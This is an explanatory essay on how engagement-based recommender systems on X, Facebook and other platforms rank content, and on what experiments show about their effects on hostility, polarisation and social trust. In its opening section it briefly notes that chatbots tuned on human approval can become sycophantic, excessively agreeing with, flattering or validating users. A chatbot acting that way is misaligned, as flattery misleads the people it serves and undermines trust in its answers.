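# How recommender and persuasion systems can manipulate people and erode social trust

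## How feeds choose what people see, and what manipulation and trust mean

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos or products, for each user. Amazon introduced the first widely known one in the late 1990s, and Netflix followed in 2000. The large social media companies adopted recommender systems in the 2010s, which now order most of what people see on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X (formerly Twitter).

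Companies tune these systems mainly on engagement, which is measured by reactions to content such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and viewing time. Developers also tune chatbots on human reactions, including whether people approve of an answer. This can produce sycophancy, where a chatbot agrees with, flatters or validates its user excessively. Critics argue that software built this way finds patterns in behaviour that users cannot see, and that it can covertly shape beliefs and relationships and, over time, erode people's trust in each other.

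Older feeds were chronological, showing posts from followed accounts, newest first. Twitter worked roughly like that until 2016. But people miss many of the posts in their feeds. Instagram reported that its users were missing 70% of them by 2016, a figure cited in Arvind Narayanan's 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*. To choose which posts people see, most platforms settled on engagement-based ranking, which orders items by how much engagement the system predicts they will get.

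### From a pile of posts to one screen

When someone opens the app, the system first gathers candidate posts, because scoring every post on the platform would take far too long. On X in 2025, this meant about 1,700 posts per user, some from accounts the user followed and the rest from strangers. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, established this by tracing the feed backwards through roughly 615,000 lines of X's published code. Filters then dropped posts that were more than 48 hours old or that the user had already seen. Meta says Facebook starts with a narrower pool, made up of everything new from a user's friends, Pages and Groups. It adds advertisements and posts from strangers near the end.

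Next, models estimate how likely the user is to react to each candidate post in each of several ways. X's model made 15 such estimates per post. Meta lists over 100 prediction models for Facebook, which draw on thousands of signals, from the time someone spends reading comments to the phone's battery level. One model estimates how many further comments a post will attract if the user comments on it or shares it. Meta also surveys users on whether a post was "worth your time", and some models predict those answers, rather than engagement, for other posts.

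Recommender systems predict how a user will react to a post mainly from how similar users reacted to similar posts in the past. Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years and skips half the videos leaves a record of over half a million reactions. Even so, the predictions about any one person are poor. Users engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms, and with a little over 5% on TikTok. The predictions are accurate in the aggregate, for finding posts that will do well with a large audience or a particular niche.

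The system then has to turn many predictions into one number, and the standard way is a weighted sum:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of each reaction)

The models learn the probabilities from data, but people at the company can set the weights, which reflect a judgement about how much a comment should count compared with a like. Some platforms predict a quantity instead of a probability. YouTube, for example, ranks videos by expected watch time. It replaced its earlier measure, clicks, in 2012 after misleading thumbnails had spread across the site.

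An invented example shows how much depends on the weights. Suppose a user could see either a family photo or an angry political post. (The probabilities are higher than real ones, to keep the arithmetic readable.)

| Post | Like | Comment | Share | Score with weights 1, 1, 1 | Score with weights 1, 10, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family photo | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Angry political post | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.88 |

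With equal weights, the photo ranks first, by 0.22 to 0.18. If a comment counts for ten likes and a share for five, the political post ranks first, with 0.08 + 0.60 + 0.20 = 0.88 against 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.35. The user's predicted reactions are the same in both cases. Even with likes and shares both weighted at 1, the political post ranks first once a comment counts for more than 1.8 likes.

Real weights can be at least this lopsided. For a time, Facebook weighted comments and reshares far above likes. X published its weights in August 2026. According to Social Media Today, a like counted 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5, and copying the post's link to share it 20. X also subtracts 43 points for a predicted tap on "not interested" and 234 for a predicted report of the post.

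Those negative weights can change which post ranks first, even when a report is unlikely. With X's figures, and a share treated as a repost, the political post scores 0.38 and the photo scores 0.16. A one-in-a-thousand chance that the user will report the political post lowers its score by 0.234 to 0.146, which puts the photo first. But the penalty depends on the viewer. Someone who shares the post's anger would almost never report it, so they would still see the political post first.

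Platforms adjust their weights often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted about an earlier release. By December 2026, X's weight for a like had moved to 0.708, according to Peter Mick, a user who follows the code, in his thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*.

Posts appear in nearly the order of their scores, but the system makes some adjustments first. The default settings in X's 2025 code multiplied a post's score by 0.75 if it came from a stranger and by 0.75 if it was a reply, so a stranger's reply kept about 56% of its score. Facebook avoids showing several posts in a row from the same Page. Without such a rule, a favourite Page that posts often could fill the screen.

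Finally, what the user does next becomes data for retraining the models, so each ranking influences later ones. These data are biased. People pay more attention to posts at the top, so a click on the first post partly reflects its position, and engineers have to separate that effect from the user's interest in the post. The system also gets no reactions to posts it never showed.

Companies test changes to these systems with A/B tests, in which a random subset of users gets the new version and the rest keep the old one. Most of these tests are short, which can make their results misleading. Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. It discovered the later drop only because it kept that test running.

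### Two kinds of hidden pattern

People who worry about "hidden patterns" in these products can mean two quite different things.

Recommender systems find regularities in people's behaviour. In 2006 Netflix released 100 million film ratings by half a million users and offered a million dollars for better predictions. The leading entries all used matrix factorisation, which treats the table of users' film ratings as the product of two smaller tables. One records how much of each attribute a film has, and the other how much each user likes that attribute. To predict a rating, the program multiplies the two figures for each attribute and adds up the results. It derives the attributes from the ratings alone, so one may well correspond to something like "comedy", but it will appear only as an unnamed, numbered column. Newer systems instead represent users and posts as points in a space of hundreds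 or thousands of dimensions, where closeness indicates likely interest. Those dimensions are also unnamed.

A regularity like this can reflect a social category such as race even if nobody intended it to. Some years ago, Black Netflix users complained that the service showed them thumbnails of minor Black characters in films with mostly white casts. Netflix answered that it did not ask users about race. The complaint and the answer could both be true, because viewing habits correlate with race closely enough for a system to infer something like race from viewing history alone.

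A dark pattern is an interface design that steers users into choices they would not otherwise make. A typical example is a small grey "cancel" link under a bright "keep my plan" button. European regulators have objected to X's blue checkmark on related grounds, because it looks like proof that X has verified an account when the holder only has to pay for a subscription. Addictive design is closely related and includes features that encourage compulsive use, such as infinite scroll and autoplay.

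Outsiders can find a dark pattern more easily than a regularity that a model has learned. A designer made the dark pattern, and anyone with a screenshot can argue about it. The learned regularity exists only as numbers inside the model, and publishing the surrounding code doesn't reveal it. Bekavac and Mayer counted 13 points at which X's running code relied on a model, service, list or setting that the company had left out. X has since published its weights, but these show only how much a predicted reply counts in the ranking, not why the model expects a particular user to reply.

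### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

A workable definition of manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgement. It differs from persuasion, which gives a person reasons or evidence to weigh, and from coercion, which uses force or threats to leave a person no acceptable alternative. Suppose a photo-storage company wants a customer to renew. Listing what the service offers and what rivals charge would be persuasion, and threatening to publish the customer's private pictures unless they paid would be coercion. Most people would call it manipulation if the company labelled the exit button "No, I don't care about my memories" and ran a countdown clock that restarted on every visit.

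The boundaries of that definition are unclear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* notes that writers typically distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion and coercion, which leaves open whether everything in between counts as manipulation. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in politics*, treats manipulation as a form of power and thinks distinguishing it from other forms is important and difficult. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, adds deception as a third related concept and concludes that philosophy still lacks a broad theory of manipulation.

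Philosophers disagree on two points that matter for feeds. Some hold that manipulation has to be hidden, but the guilt-tripping button is in plain sight. Others hold that someone has to intend it, but with a feed it is often hard to find anyone who did. For example, the advertisements featuring earwax or toenail fungus that appear beside news articles can become common without a cynic choosing them. Narayanan explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that if one person in a thousand clicks out of morbid curiosity, that is a good click rate for an advertisement, and the system doesn't measure the disgust of the other 999. Advertisers then notice what gets clicks and make more of it.

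A ranked feed is also an unusual kind of influence because it changes which essays and whose angry posts users see without making any argument of its own. The essay at the top may be perfectly reasonable, but users usually get little or no explanation of why it was chosen.

### Three things that surveys measure

"Trust" covers at least two separate attitudes, and writers on social media often run both together with political hostility, which is a third.

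Social trust is the belief that most people, including strangers, can be trusted. The standard survey question, used for decades in the American General Social Survey and the World Values Survey, is whether most people can be trusted or one needs to be very careful in dealing with people. Researchers report the share who say most people can be trusted. Other surveys use a scale from 0 to 10, which detects smaller changes.

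Institutional trust is confidence in bodies such as government, courts, science and the press. Survey respondents rate their confidence in each institution on a list, typically from "a great deal" down to "hardly any". A fall in these ratings isn't always bad, because someone who stops trusting a corrupt court is judging it more accurately.

Affective polarisation is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Researchers usually measure it with a feeling thermometer, a scale from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). A voter who rates their own party at 80 and the opposing party at 25 has a gap of 55. The gap can grow because people have cooled towards their opponents or because they have warmed to their own side, so it helps to look at both ratings. Affective polarisation also differs from disagreement over policy, but the literature uses the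 word "polarisation" inconsistently. Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, note at least twelve definitions in use.

These attitudes can change independently. Many people detest the other party but still trust strangers enough to leave their front door unlocked. So an experiment that warms feelings towards political opponents by two degrees is evidence about affective polarisation, but it doesn't show whether people trust strangers more.

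### How to read the experiments

If heavy users of social media are more hostile than light users, the feed may have made them hostile, or hostile people may be more drawn to the feed. To test whether the feed is the cause, researchers can randomly assign some users to, say, a chronological feed while others keep the ranked one. The groups then differ only by chance at the start, so if they later differ by more than chance would explain, the change of feed is the likely cause. In a deactivation experiment, researchers test the effect of the whole platform by paying randomly chosen users to leave for a time and comparing them with those who stay.

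Studies use different scales, so researchers often express an effect in standard deviations (s.d.), a measure of how spread out the answers are. If ratings of the opposing party have a standard deviation of 20 degrees, a change of 2 degrees is an effect of 0.1 s.d. If the answers follow a bell curve, that would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 54th percentile. Psychologists commonly call an effect of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Those labels don't account for how many people an effect reaches, and Facebook's feed alone reaches more than two billion.

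Random assignment can miss important effects of recommender systems because people affect one another. Pappalardo and colleagues point out that users in the comparison group still feel the indirect effects of what the system recommends to everyone else. If ranking makes a newspaper shriller, for instance, readers in both groups get the shriller newspaper, so comparing the groups would not reveal the change. Narayanan goes further in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay and argues that experiments on individual users cannot measure society-wide harms even in theory. That may be too strong, since researchers can, at least in principle, randomise whole towns or networks of friends. Still, a small effect among individuals does not rule out a larger one on everybody at once.

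### Three positions

Critics of engagement-based ranking say it damages trust between people because it promotes what provokes users over what they value. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that researchers found this mismatch in the feeds of 715 X users. Sceptics reply that feeds have only small effects on what people believe and how they feel about each other. Others, many of them philosophers and lawyers, hold that hidden influence over people's choices is wrong whatever its effects, because it bypasses their judgement.

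## The case that engagement ranking damages trust between people

Critics argue that engagement ranking damages trust between people even if nobody at Facebook or X wants them to fall out. In their account, hostile posts get reactions, so a system that ranks by predicted reactions favours them. Publishers and politicians notice and make more of them. People who scroll through these posts come to believe that others are angrier and more extreme than they are. The feed also replaces newsrooms, libraries and election offices in separating claims that deserve trust from claims that don't.

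These steps rest on different kinds of evidence. An audit and several experiments provide evidence about what the feed selects and what readers learn from it. Most of what outsiders know about publishers and politicians comes from leaked company documents. The claim about newsrooms and election offices is an argument supported by examples but no measurements.

### Hostile posts get reactions

*Hostility towards outsiders motivates engagement on social media* (Hedrih, 2025) describes an analysis of nearly 3 million Facebook and Twitter posts by news outlets and members of the US Congress. People shared posts about the opposing political side twice as often as posts about their own. This is a correlation, and posts about opponents may differ in other ways, such as by covering bigger news. *Social identity shapes antecedents and functional outcomes* (Brady and Van Bavel, 2025) provides stronger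 evidence of causation from five experiments on 2,498 people. Adding moral-emotional words to a political message, such as calling a budget "shameful" instead of "mistaken", made people more willing to share it.

Neither result shows that ranking makes matters worse, because someone who follows angry accounts will see angry posts in any order. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of Twitter designed to separate the effect of ranking from the effect of whom people follow. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users to install a browser extension, which hid each person's feed while it copied the first ten tweets selected by Twitter's engagement-based ranking. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then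 answered questions about all twenty or so tweets in random order.

For every tweet, participants judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it. Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from behaviour, from stated preferences, which people report when asked. Engagement-based ranking treats a click or a reply as a revealed preference. If the ranking simply gave people what they wanted, participants should also have said they wanted the tweets it selected.

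The table gives the differences Milli and colleagues found, in standard deviations. A plus sign means the figure was higher for the engagement-ranked tweets than for the newest ones.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranked tweets were more partisan and more hostile to the other side, each by 0.24 standard deviations. After reading them, people felt worse about their opponents by 0.17 standard deviations and better about their own side by 0.08. They felt slightly happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected the ranked tweets to leave readers happier and less angry, since a platform wants people to come back.

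Most of these effects are small by conventional standards, though the effect on anger in political tweets is close to large. The result on preferences matters most to critics. Twitter's own tests had shown that people spend more time on the platform with engagement-based ranking than with a chronological feed. Engagement-based ranking therefore kept users on the platform longer while showing them political tweets they wanted less, which makes it hard to defend as a service to them.

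The same data cast doubt on the obvious remedy of ranking posts by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues re-sorted each person's tweets this way and kept the top ten. Anger and hostility fell, but almost entirely because people saw fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on their own side. Attacks on their opponents stayed about as common. The researchers found no significant difference between this selection and Twitter's in how people felt about the two sides. They had only about twenty tweets per person, half of them picked for engagement, so there may have been few civil posts by opponents to choose from.

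The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The audit also recorded how people felt straight after a tweet, and those feelings may not last.

A later study, which compared the feeds of 715 X users with their stated values, suggests that replies are one way the mismatch arises. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that replies made up 6.8% of participants' interactions but had an outsized influence on what X showed them next. Users often replied to posts that clashed with their values, so a system that treats replies as a sign of interest will show them more posts they object to.

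The study was observational, so it cannot prove that loop on its own. But Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, has confirmed part of it, saying the reply predictor had been the largest source of "ragebait", posts that provoke angry responses. In mid-2026 X boosted that predictor fifteenfold for friends' posts, which Bier said cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

### What publishers and parties learnt from Facebook

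In late 2017 Facebook's users were commenting, liking and resharing less than before. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, uses internal documents to describe how staff built a new ranking measure, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), in just over a month. In public, Facebook presented the change as good for users. Mosseri (2018), who then ran the feed, said in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing* that it would be "less about consuming media in isolation" and more about connecting with people. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result.

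Facebook gave 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text, 15 for a reply to an event invitation, and 30 for a "significant" comment, message or reshare. A comment counted as significant if it contained at least five different "tokens", which are roughly words. Facebook then multiplied the total by a figure for how close the two people were (0.3 for strangers). The scale did not account for tone. A seven-word insult to a stranger could earn 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, nine times the value of a like before the multiplier.

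Facebook had surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful. Respondents cared more about who they were interacting with than about the type of interaction, and many put little value on having their posts reshared. Jenna Burrell, of the research institute Data & Society, told Metz that the surveys, as documented, didn't cover what people had written in their posts and comments.

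The measure slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of people using Facebook each day. But by the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, was complaining to Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) quote his email in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal article based on leaked documents. Peretti cited a BuzzFeed list of things that white people are guilty of saying, which had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. He said that BuzzFeed's articles on self-care and animals were struggling to reach readers, and that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

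In November 2018 a Facebook analyst found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and that other popular publishers had the same problem. Nieman Lab (2021) describes a 2019 report from outside Facebook, which found that the ranking change had pushed up articles on abortion, religion and guns.

Political parties told Facebook's researchers much the same thing in 2019. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change. Spanish parties had learnt that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works". Hagey and Horwitz also report that some European parties had shifted their policy positions towards what did well on the platform.

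These documents are the best evidence that the incentive influenced real decisions, but most of it is testimony from people with a stake in the matter. BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for traffic, and a political party that runs nasty campaigns has a reason to blame an algorithm. There was also no comparison group of parties still working under the old ranking. Insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% over 15 months, but that period began with the clashes over Catalan separatism in the autumn of 2017, before Facebook's change. Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, said that some partisan divisions had been growing long before the company existed.

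Facebook's own tests are harder to dismiss. One part of the ranking formula boosted posts that the system predicted people would share or comment on further down a chain of reshares. Early tests showed that weakening this part for political and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. When staff proposed going further, Zuckerberg answered, according to a colleague, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." The tests are good evidence that the formula spread falsehoods, but they don't settle whether it also spread hostility.

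*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reported that from 2017 Facebook counted every emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. One employee warned that this could favour controversial posts over agreeable ones, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*. Facebook later cut the angry face to 1.5 points and then, in 2020, to zero. Metz found that staff had first asked the communications team whether 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public.

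Similar accusations continued after MSI. Arise News' *Meta, TikTok Put Engagement Ahead Of Safety, Exposing Users To Harmful Content* reports that in 2026 more than a dozen whistleblowers and insiders told the BBC that Meta and TikTok had put users at risk despite internal research showing that outrage fuelled engagement. Both companies denied wrongdoing.

### Readers mistake the feed for other people

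Most people know few of their political opponents personally, so they judge what those opponents are like partly from the posts they see. Brady, Lindstrom and colleagues built a theory on this in *Algorithm-mediated social learning in online social networks*. The theory holds that people pay special attention to prestigious, in-group, moral and emotional (PRIME) information. These biases used to be helpful. In Scientific American's *Social Media Algorithms Warp How People Learn from Each Other*, Brady explains that copying successful people is efficient, and that noticing who breaks moral rules helps a community keep cooperating.

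The theory predicts that the same biases will mislead people in a feed ranked for engagement. PRIME posts hold attention, so ranking shows people more of them, whether or not they are accurate or typical. Some users also fake prestige to win an audience. Brady doesn't think anyone designed ranking to disrupt cooperation. "It's just that its goals are different," he said in Northwestern University's *Social media algorithms exploit how humans learn from their peers* (2023).

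An invented example shows how much ranking could mislead a sensible reader. Suppose 100 members of a party each post once a day, and 10 of the posts insult the other party. A random sample of 20 posts would contain about 2 insults. Suppose ranking then makes an insulting post five times as likely to appear as any other post. The insults now have a total weight of 10 × 5 = 50, and the other posts have a weight of 90, so insults make up 50/140 of the feed, or about 7 posts in 20. A reader who takes the feed as a fair sample will conclude that about a third of the party talks like this, when only a tenth does.

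Brady and co-authors tested the theory on 7,295 people in four preregistered studies, meaning that they recorded their plans in advance. In *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning*, they describe a simulated social media site where they controlled the ranking. Engagement-based ranking filled the feeds with political posts that were moral, emotional and in line with the user's own side. As a result, participants overestimated how normal such posts were, and those who overestimated it were more inclined to post that way themselves.

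The claim that ranking causes misperception is well supported, because the researchers manipulated the ranking. The claim that misperception then affects what people post is weaker. The researchers inferred it from a statistical link between what participants believed and what they intended to post, which could also arise if people who like posting angry things assume that everyone does. What someone intends to post after using a simulated site may also differ from what they would post in front of friends. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes a 2026 field experiment in which Brady studied the question on Bluesky, a live social network similar to X.

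The four studies also tested bridging-based ranking, which favours content valued by people on opposing sides. It reduced the moral and emotional posts, but it misinformed participants too, because they then underestimated how common some of those posts were. *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026), from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes a separate experiment by Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen in which bridging-based ranking could promote consensus and simple changes to ranking substantially influenced the beliefs people formed.

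People also misread individual posts. In a field survey on Twitter, Brady asked users how outraged they felt when they posted, and asked observers to judge that outrage from the posts. The observers saw more outrage than the users reported. So a reader may see an unusually angry selection of posts and also overestimate the anger in each one.

The experiments on moral language suggest how engagement ranking could damage trust. Brady and Van Bavel found that when partisans shared morally charged messages, their own side saw them as more committed, while the other side saw them as less open-minded and less worth talking to. That is a loss of trust in particular opponents. None of these studies used surveys of trust, which would be needed to tell whether the loss spreads to strangers in general.

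### How ranking displaces sounder ways of knowing

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay *Algorithmic Displacement of Social Trust*, Laufer and Nissenbaum (2023) make a different complaint, which would apply even if every post in the feed were polite.

The essay starts from how little people know at first hand. Almost everything they believe about distant wars or the safety of vaccines comes from others, so they need a way to tell whom to believe. Societies have developed what the essay calls processes for this, which are arrangements of rules, norms and institutions with a purpose. Peer review is one, and so are newspapers' rules for naming and checking sources. If a process is sound, meaning that it generally achieves its purpose, people have good reason to trust its results even when they can't check them personally.

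Engagement-based ranking instead aims to hold attention that the company can sell to advertisers. The posts it promotes may well be true, but "only accidentally". This matters more because people use feeds to find out what is happening in the world, not only for amusement. Ranking now does work that older processes did, without sharing their purpose. Laufer and Nissenbaum compare it to an invasive species that chokes out what grew there before.

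Their main example is a woman who believes that Donald Trump won the 2020 US presidential election, which Joe Biden won. Asked why, she says that Trump said so on Twitter and that many other people in her feed confirmed it. Her reasoning is understandable, since agreement among many witnesses is normally good evidence. But Twitter's system showed her those tweets because it predicted that she would react to them, so ten such confirmations are much weaker evidence than ten independent witnesses. The official result rests on voter registration, rules for polling stations, safeguards against fraud, counting procedures and conventions about who announces the winner. All of these exist to establish whom the voters chose, and officials can revise them when they fail.

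On this view, deleting false posts leaves the underlying problem in place. The woman would still be relying on a process that wasn't designed to determine who won an election, and the next false claim could reach her the same way.

The essay's most concrete example of displacement is the practice of citing sources, which journalists and scholars follow so that readers can check them. Twitter apparently penalised posts that linked to other sites, which rewarded people for posting a screenshot of a striking headline or chart without the link. Readers then could not easily trace the claim.

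Laufer and Nissenbaum don't want the old gatekeepers back, and they accept that an algorithm can earn trust if it suits its task. Reddit, a discussion site, ranks posts partly by users' votes, which may work well for finding funny or inspiring posts but is a poor way to establish the risks of a vaccine.

The argument is a persuasive reason to be wary of what a feed promotes, and it needs no experiment. But the claim that feeds are displacing sounder processes is historical, and examples can't show how often this happens. Some people who see a rumour in their feed check it elsewhere, and a feed can lead readers to newspapers they would never have opened. Despite the essay's title, much of it is about trust in institutions more than trust in strangers.

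Engagement ranking may also displace some of the meaning of friendship. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin's *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* describes a 2018 presentation in which a Facebook employee asked, "Is Ranking Good?" The employee thought it probably was, since people use Facebook less as soon as the company switches ranking off. But the employee also argued that ranking leaves almost no downside to adding friends, because a dull acquaintance's posts will rarely appear. Accepting someone as a friend then stops meaning "I care about you" and comes to mean that they might post something interesting one day. Colleagues disagreed in the comments. The employee's reasoning about friendship is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it.

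### Amplified compared with what?

Critics often say that ranking "amplifies" hostility, which implies a comparison, usually with a chronological feed. Dean Eckles, who approaches the subject from statistics and social science, warned a US Senate subcommittee in 2021 that comparing two rankings of the same content can be substantially misleading.

A chronological feed isn't neutral, because it favours whoever posts most. A news outlet that posts forty times a day gets forty times as many places in the feed as a cousin who posts once. A ranking that showed one post from each would "amplify" the cousin relative to the chronological feed, though most people would call it fairer.

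A chronological feed also depends partly on ranking. Milli and colleagues note that any angry tweets people write to suit the ranked feed also appear in the chronological one, and that users choose whom to follow partly from what ranking has shown them. The audit may therefore understate the long-run effect of ranking on what people see. This is only limited support for the critics, because nobody can observe what Twitter would have been like without ranking or say how large the understatement is.

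Laufer and Nissenbaum reply that looking for a neutral baseline is a mistake. If amplification means departing from a baseline feed, the baseline itself escapes criticism, even though somebody designed it too. They instead define amplification as any systematic procedure that a platform uses to expand the reach of content, and ask whether the procedure suits its purpose and whether it has displaced something that served the purpose better. A chronological feed could also fail that test. The drawback is that this turns a question of measurement into one about purposes, on which people differ. Someone who opens an app to be entertained, for example, has little reason to complain that it failed to inform them.

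Another way around the problem is to compare the feed with what its users say they want. When users in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) chose the values they wanted their feeds to reflect, ranking by those values produced an order uncorrelated with the engagement ranking. This standard isn't neutral either, since people may ask for very little from the other political side. But if a user says she doesn't want the political tweets Twitter picked for her, her complaint holds whichever feed counts as normal.

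## The case that feeds have small effects on what people believe

Sceptics mostly accept that engagement-based ranking favours hostile posts, but doubt that those posts have much effect on the people who read them. In their view, people largely choose what they see, few see extreme material, and Americans were growing to dislike the other party long before Facebook existed. Their best evidence comes from experiments on tens of thousands of Facebook and Instagram users, in which large changes to the feed, or weeks without it, barely changed political attitudes.

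### What people see on Facebook

Many people worry that feeds create "echo chambers", where people hear only from their own side. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) measured how common this was in the summer of 2020 among all American adults who used Facebook, about 231 million a month. They estimated each user's politics with Facebook's own software, and judged Pages and groups by the politics of their audiences.

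The median user got 50.4% of what they saw from like-minded friends, Pages and groups, 14.7% from the other side, and the rest from sources with no clear leaning. For 20.6% of users, more than three-quarters of posts came from their own side. But political posts made up only 6.9% of the median user's feed, and news 6.7%. For example, a conservative uncle's holiday photos counted as like-minded content for his conservative niece, which means that much of the apparent echo chamber had nothing to do with politics.

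The Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023) reports on political news links that users had posted at least 100 times and that Facebook's outside fact-checkers had rated false. Such links were a very small share of political news, and 97% of them had more conservative than liberal viewers.

These figures are evidence against the idea that everyone lives in an echo chamber. But roughly a fifth of 231 million is about 48 million people, and a feed that affected only them could matter a great deal in a close election.

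It is harder to establish whether people choose this for themselves. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) summarises a study of 208 million American users that found more political segregation in posts from Pages and groups, which people pick to suit their politics, than in posts from friends. This supports the sceptics. But the study also compared the political news people could have seen with what Facebook showed them and what they then clicked on or shared. Liberals and conservatives were further apart at each step, so ranking seems to add to the segregation that people's own choices produce.

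### Three changes to the feed

To find out whether any of this affects attitudes, academics and Meta staff ran a set of experiments around the 2020 presidential election. For three months, they changed the feeds of randomly chosen users who had agreed to take part, and surveyed them along the way. The academics had the final say over the papers, and Meta could not block publication. Michael Wagner, a professor the project had asked to assess its independence, concluded that Meta had shaped the agenda enough to limit that independence, though he called the studies rigorous.

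*Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (Princeton SPIA, 2023) describes an experiment in which some of about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users had their ranked feed replaced with a chronological one. They spent about a fifth less time on Facebook than those who kept the ranked feed. They saw 43% fewer uncivil posts, but 15% more political content and 69% more content from untrustworthy sources, whose share of the feed rose from 2.6% to about 4.4%. Yet they were no less hostile to the other party, no closer to it on policy and no better or worse informed about politics.

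The null result is a little less surprising given that mixture, because a feed that is politer but also more political and less reliable might push people in opposite directions. The experiment is good evidence that a chronological feed won't fix polarisation, but weaker evidence that nothing in the ranked feed contributes to it.

In another experiment, also with about 23,000 Facebook users, the researchers removed every reshared post from some people's feeds. This cut political news by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 31%. It had no detectable effect on polarisation, trust in the media or confidence in political institutions, but it left people knowing less about the news. Andrew Guess, who led the study, explained that reshares carry more material from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones, so removing them takes away more good information than bad.

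Nyhan and colleagues tested the echo chamber directly, on 23,377 people. Facebook demoted all posts from like-minded sources as far as it could without leaving some feeds nearly empty. The like-minded share of the feed fell from 53.7% to 36.2%, or 92 posts a day instead of 143. Sources with no clear leaning filled most of the gap, and the share from the other side rose from 20.7% to 27.9%.

None of the eight attitudes the researchers had chosen in advance changed measurably, including affective polarisation, extremity of views and belief in false claims. Seven of the eight estimates were 0.03 standard deviations or smaller. If ratings of the other party have a standard deviation of 20 degrees, 0.03 standard deviations is about half a degree on the feeling thermometer. For each attitude, the researchers could rule out an effect of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

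They also checked whether a minority of people were more affected than the average, such as those whose feeds had been especially one-sided. They made 272 comparisons among subgroups and found no significant effect in any. This is a problem for the argument that feeds radicalise a few people without affecting most, although such a test could only detect an effect in a fairly large group.

People in the experiment also became more likely to engage with the like-minded posts they still saw. The researchers take this as a sign that changing an algorithm can't fully counteract people's taste for agreeable content. They suggest that attitudes didn't change because politics is a small part of Facebook, Facebook is a small part of what most people read and watch, and few voters change their minds in the last weeks of a bitter campaign. They also point out that, for ethical reasons, they only reduced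 like-minded content. Increasing it might have had a larger effect.

### Paying people to leave

In a deactivation experiment, people stop using the platform entirely, so if Facebook makes its users more hostile, those who leave might be expected to become less hostile.

| Experiment | Time off Facebook | What happened to those who left |
|---|---|---|
| US midterms, 2018 | 4 weeks | Less polarised on a broad index; knew less news; happier |
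| Bosnia and Herzegovina, 2019 | 1 week | More polarised against other ethnic groups; knew less news; happier |
| US presidential election, 2020 | 6 weeks | No significant change in polarisation; knew less news; slightly happier |
| French presidential election, 2022 | About 3 weeks | No change in polarisation; knew less news; slightly happier |
| US presidential election, 2024 | 2 weeks | Little evidence of dramatic harm from Facebook |

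The 2018 experiment gives critics the most support. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, found that people paid to leave Facebook before the midterms became less polarised, and that many kept using it less after the payments stopped. But the result depends heavily on how polarisation is defined. One of the index's seven components measured how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view, and the effect roughly halves without it. People moved closer on policy by 0.10 standard deviations, but affective polarisation fell by only 0.06, which could have been chance.

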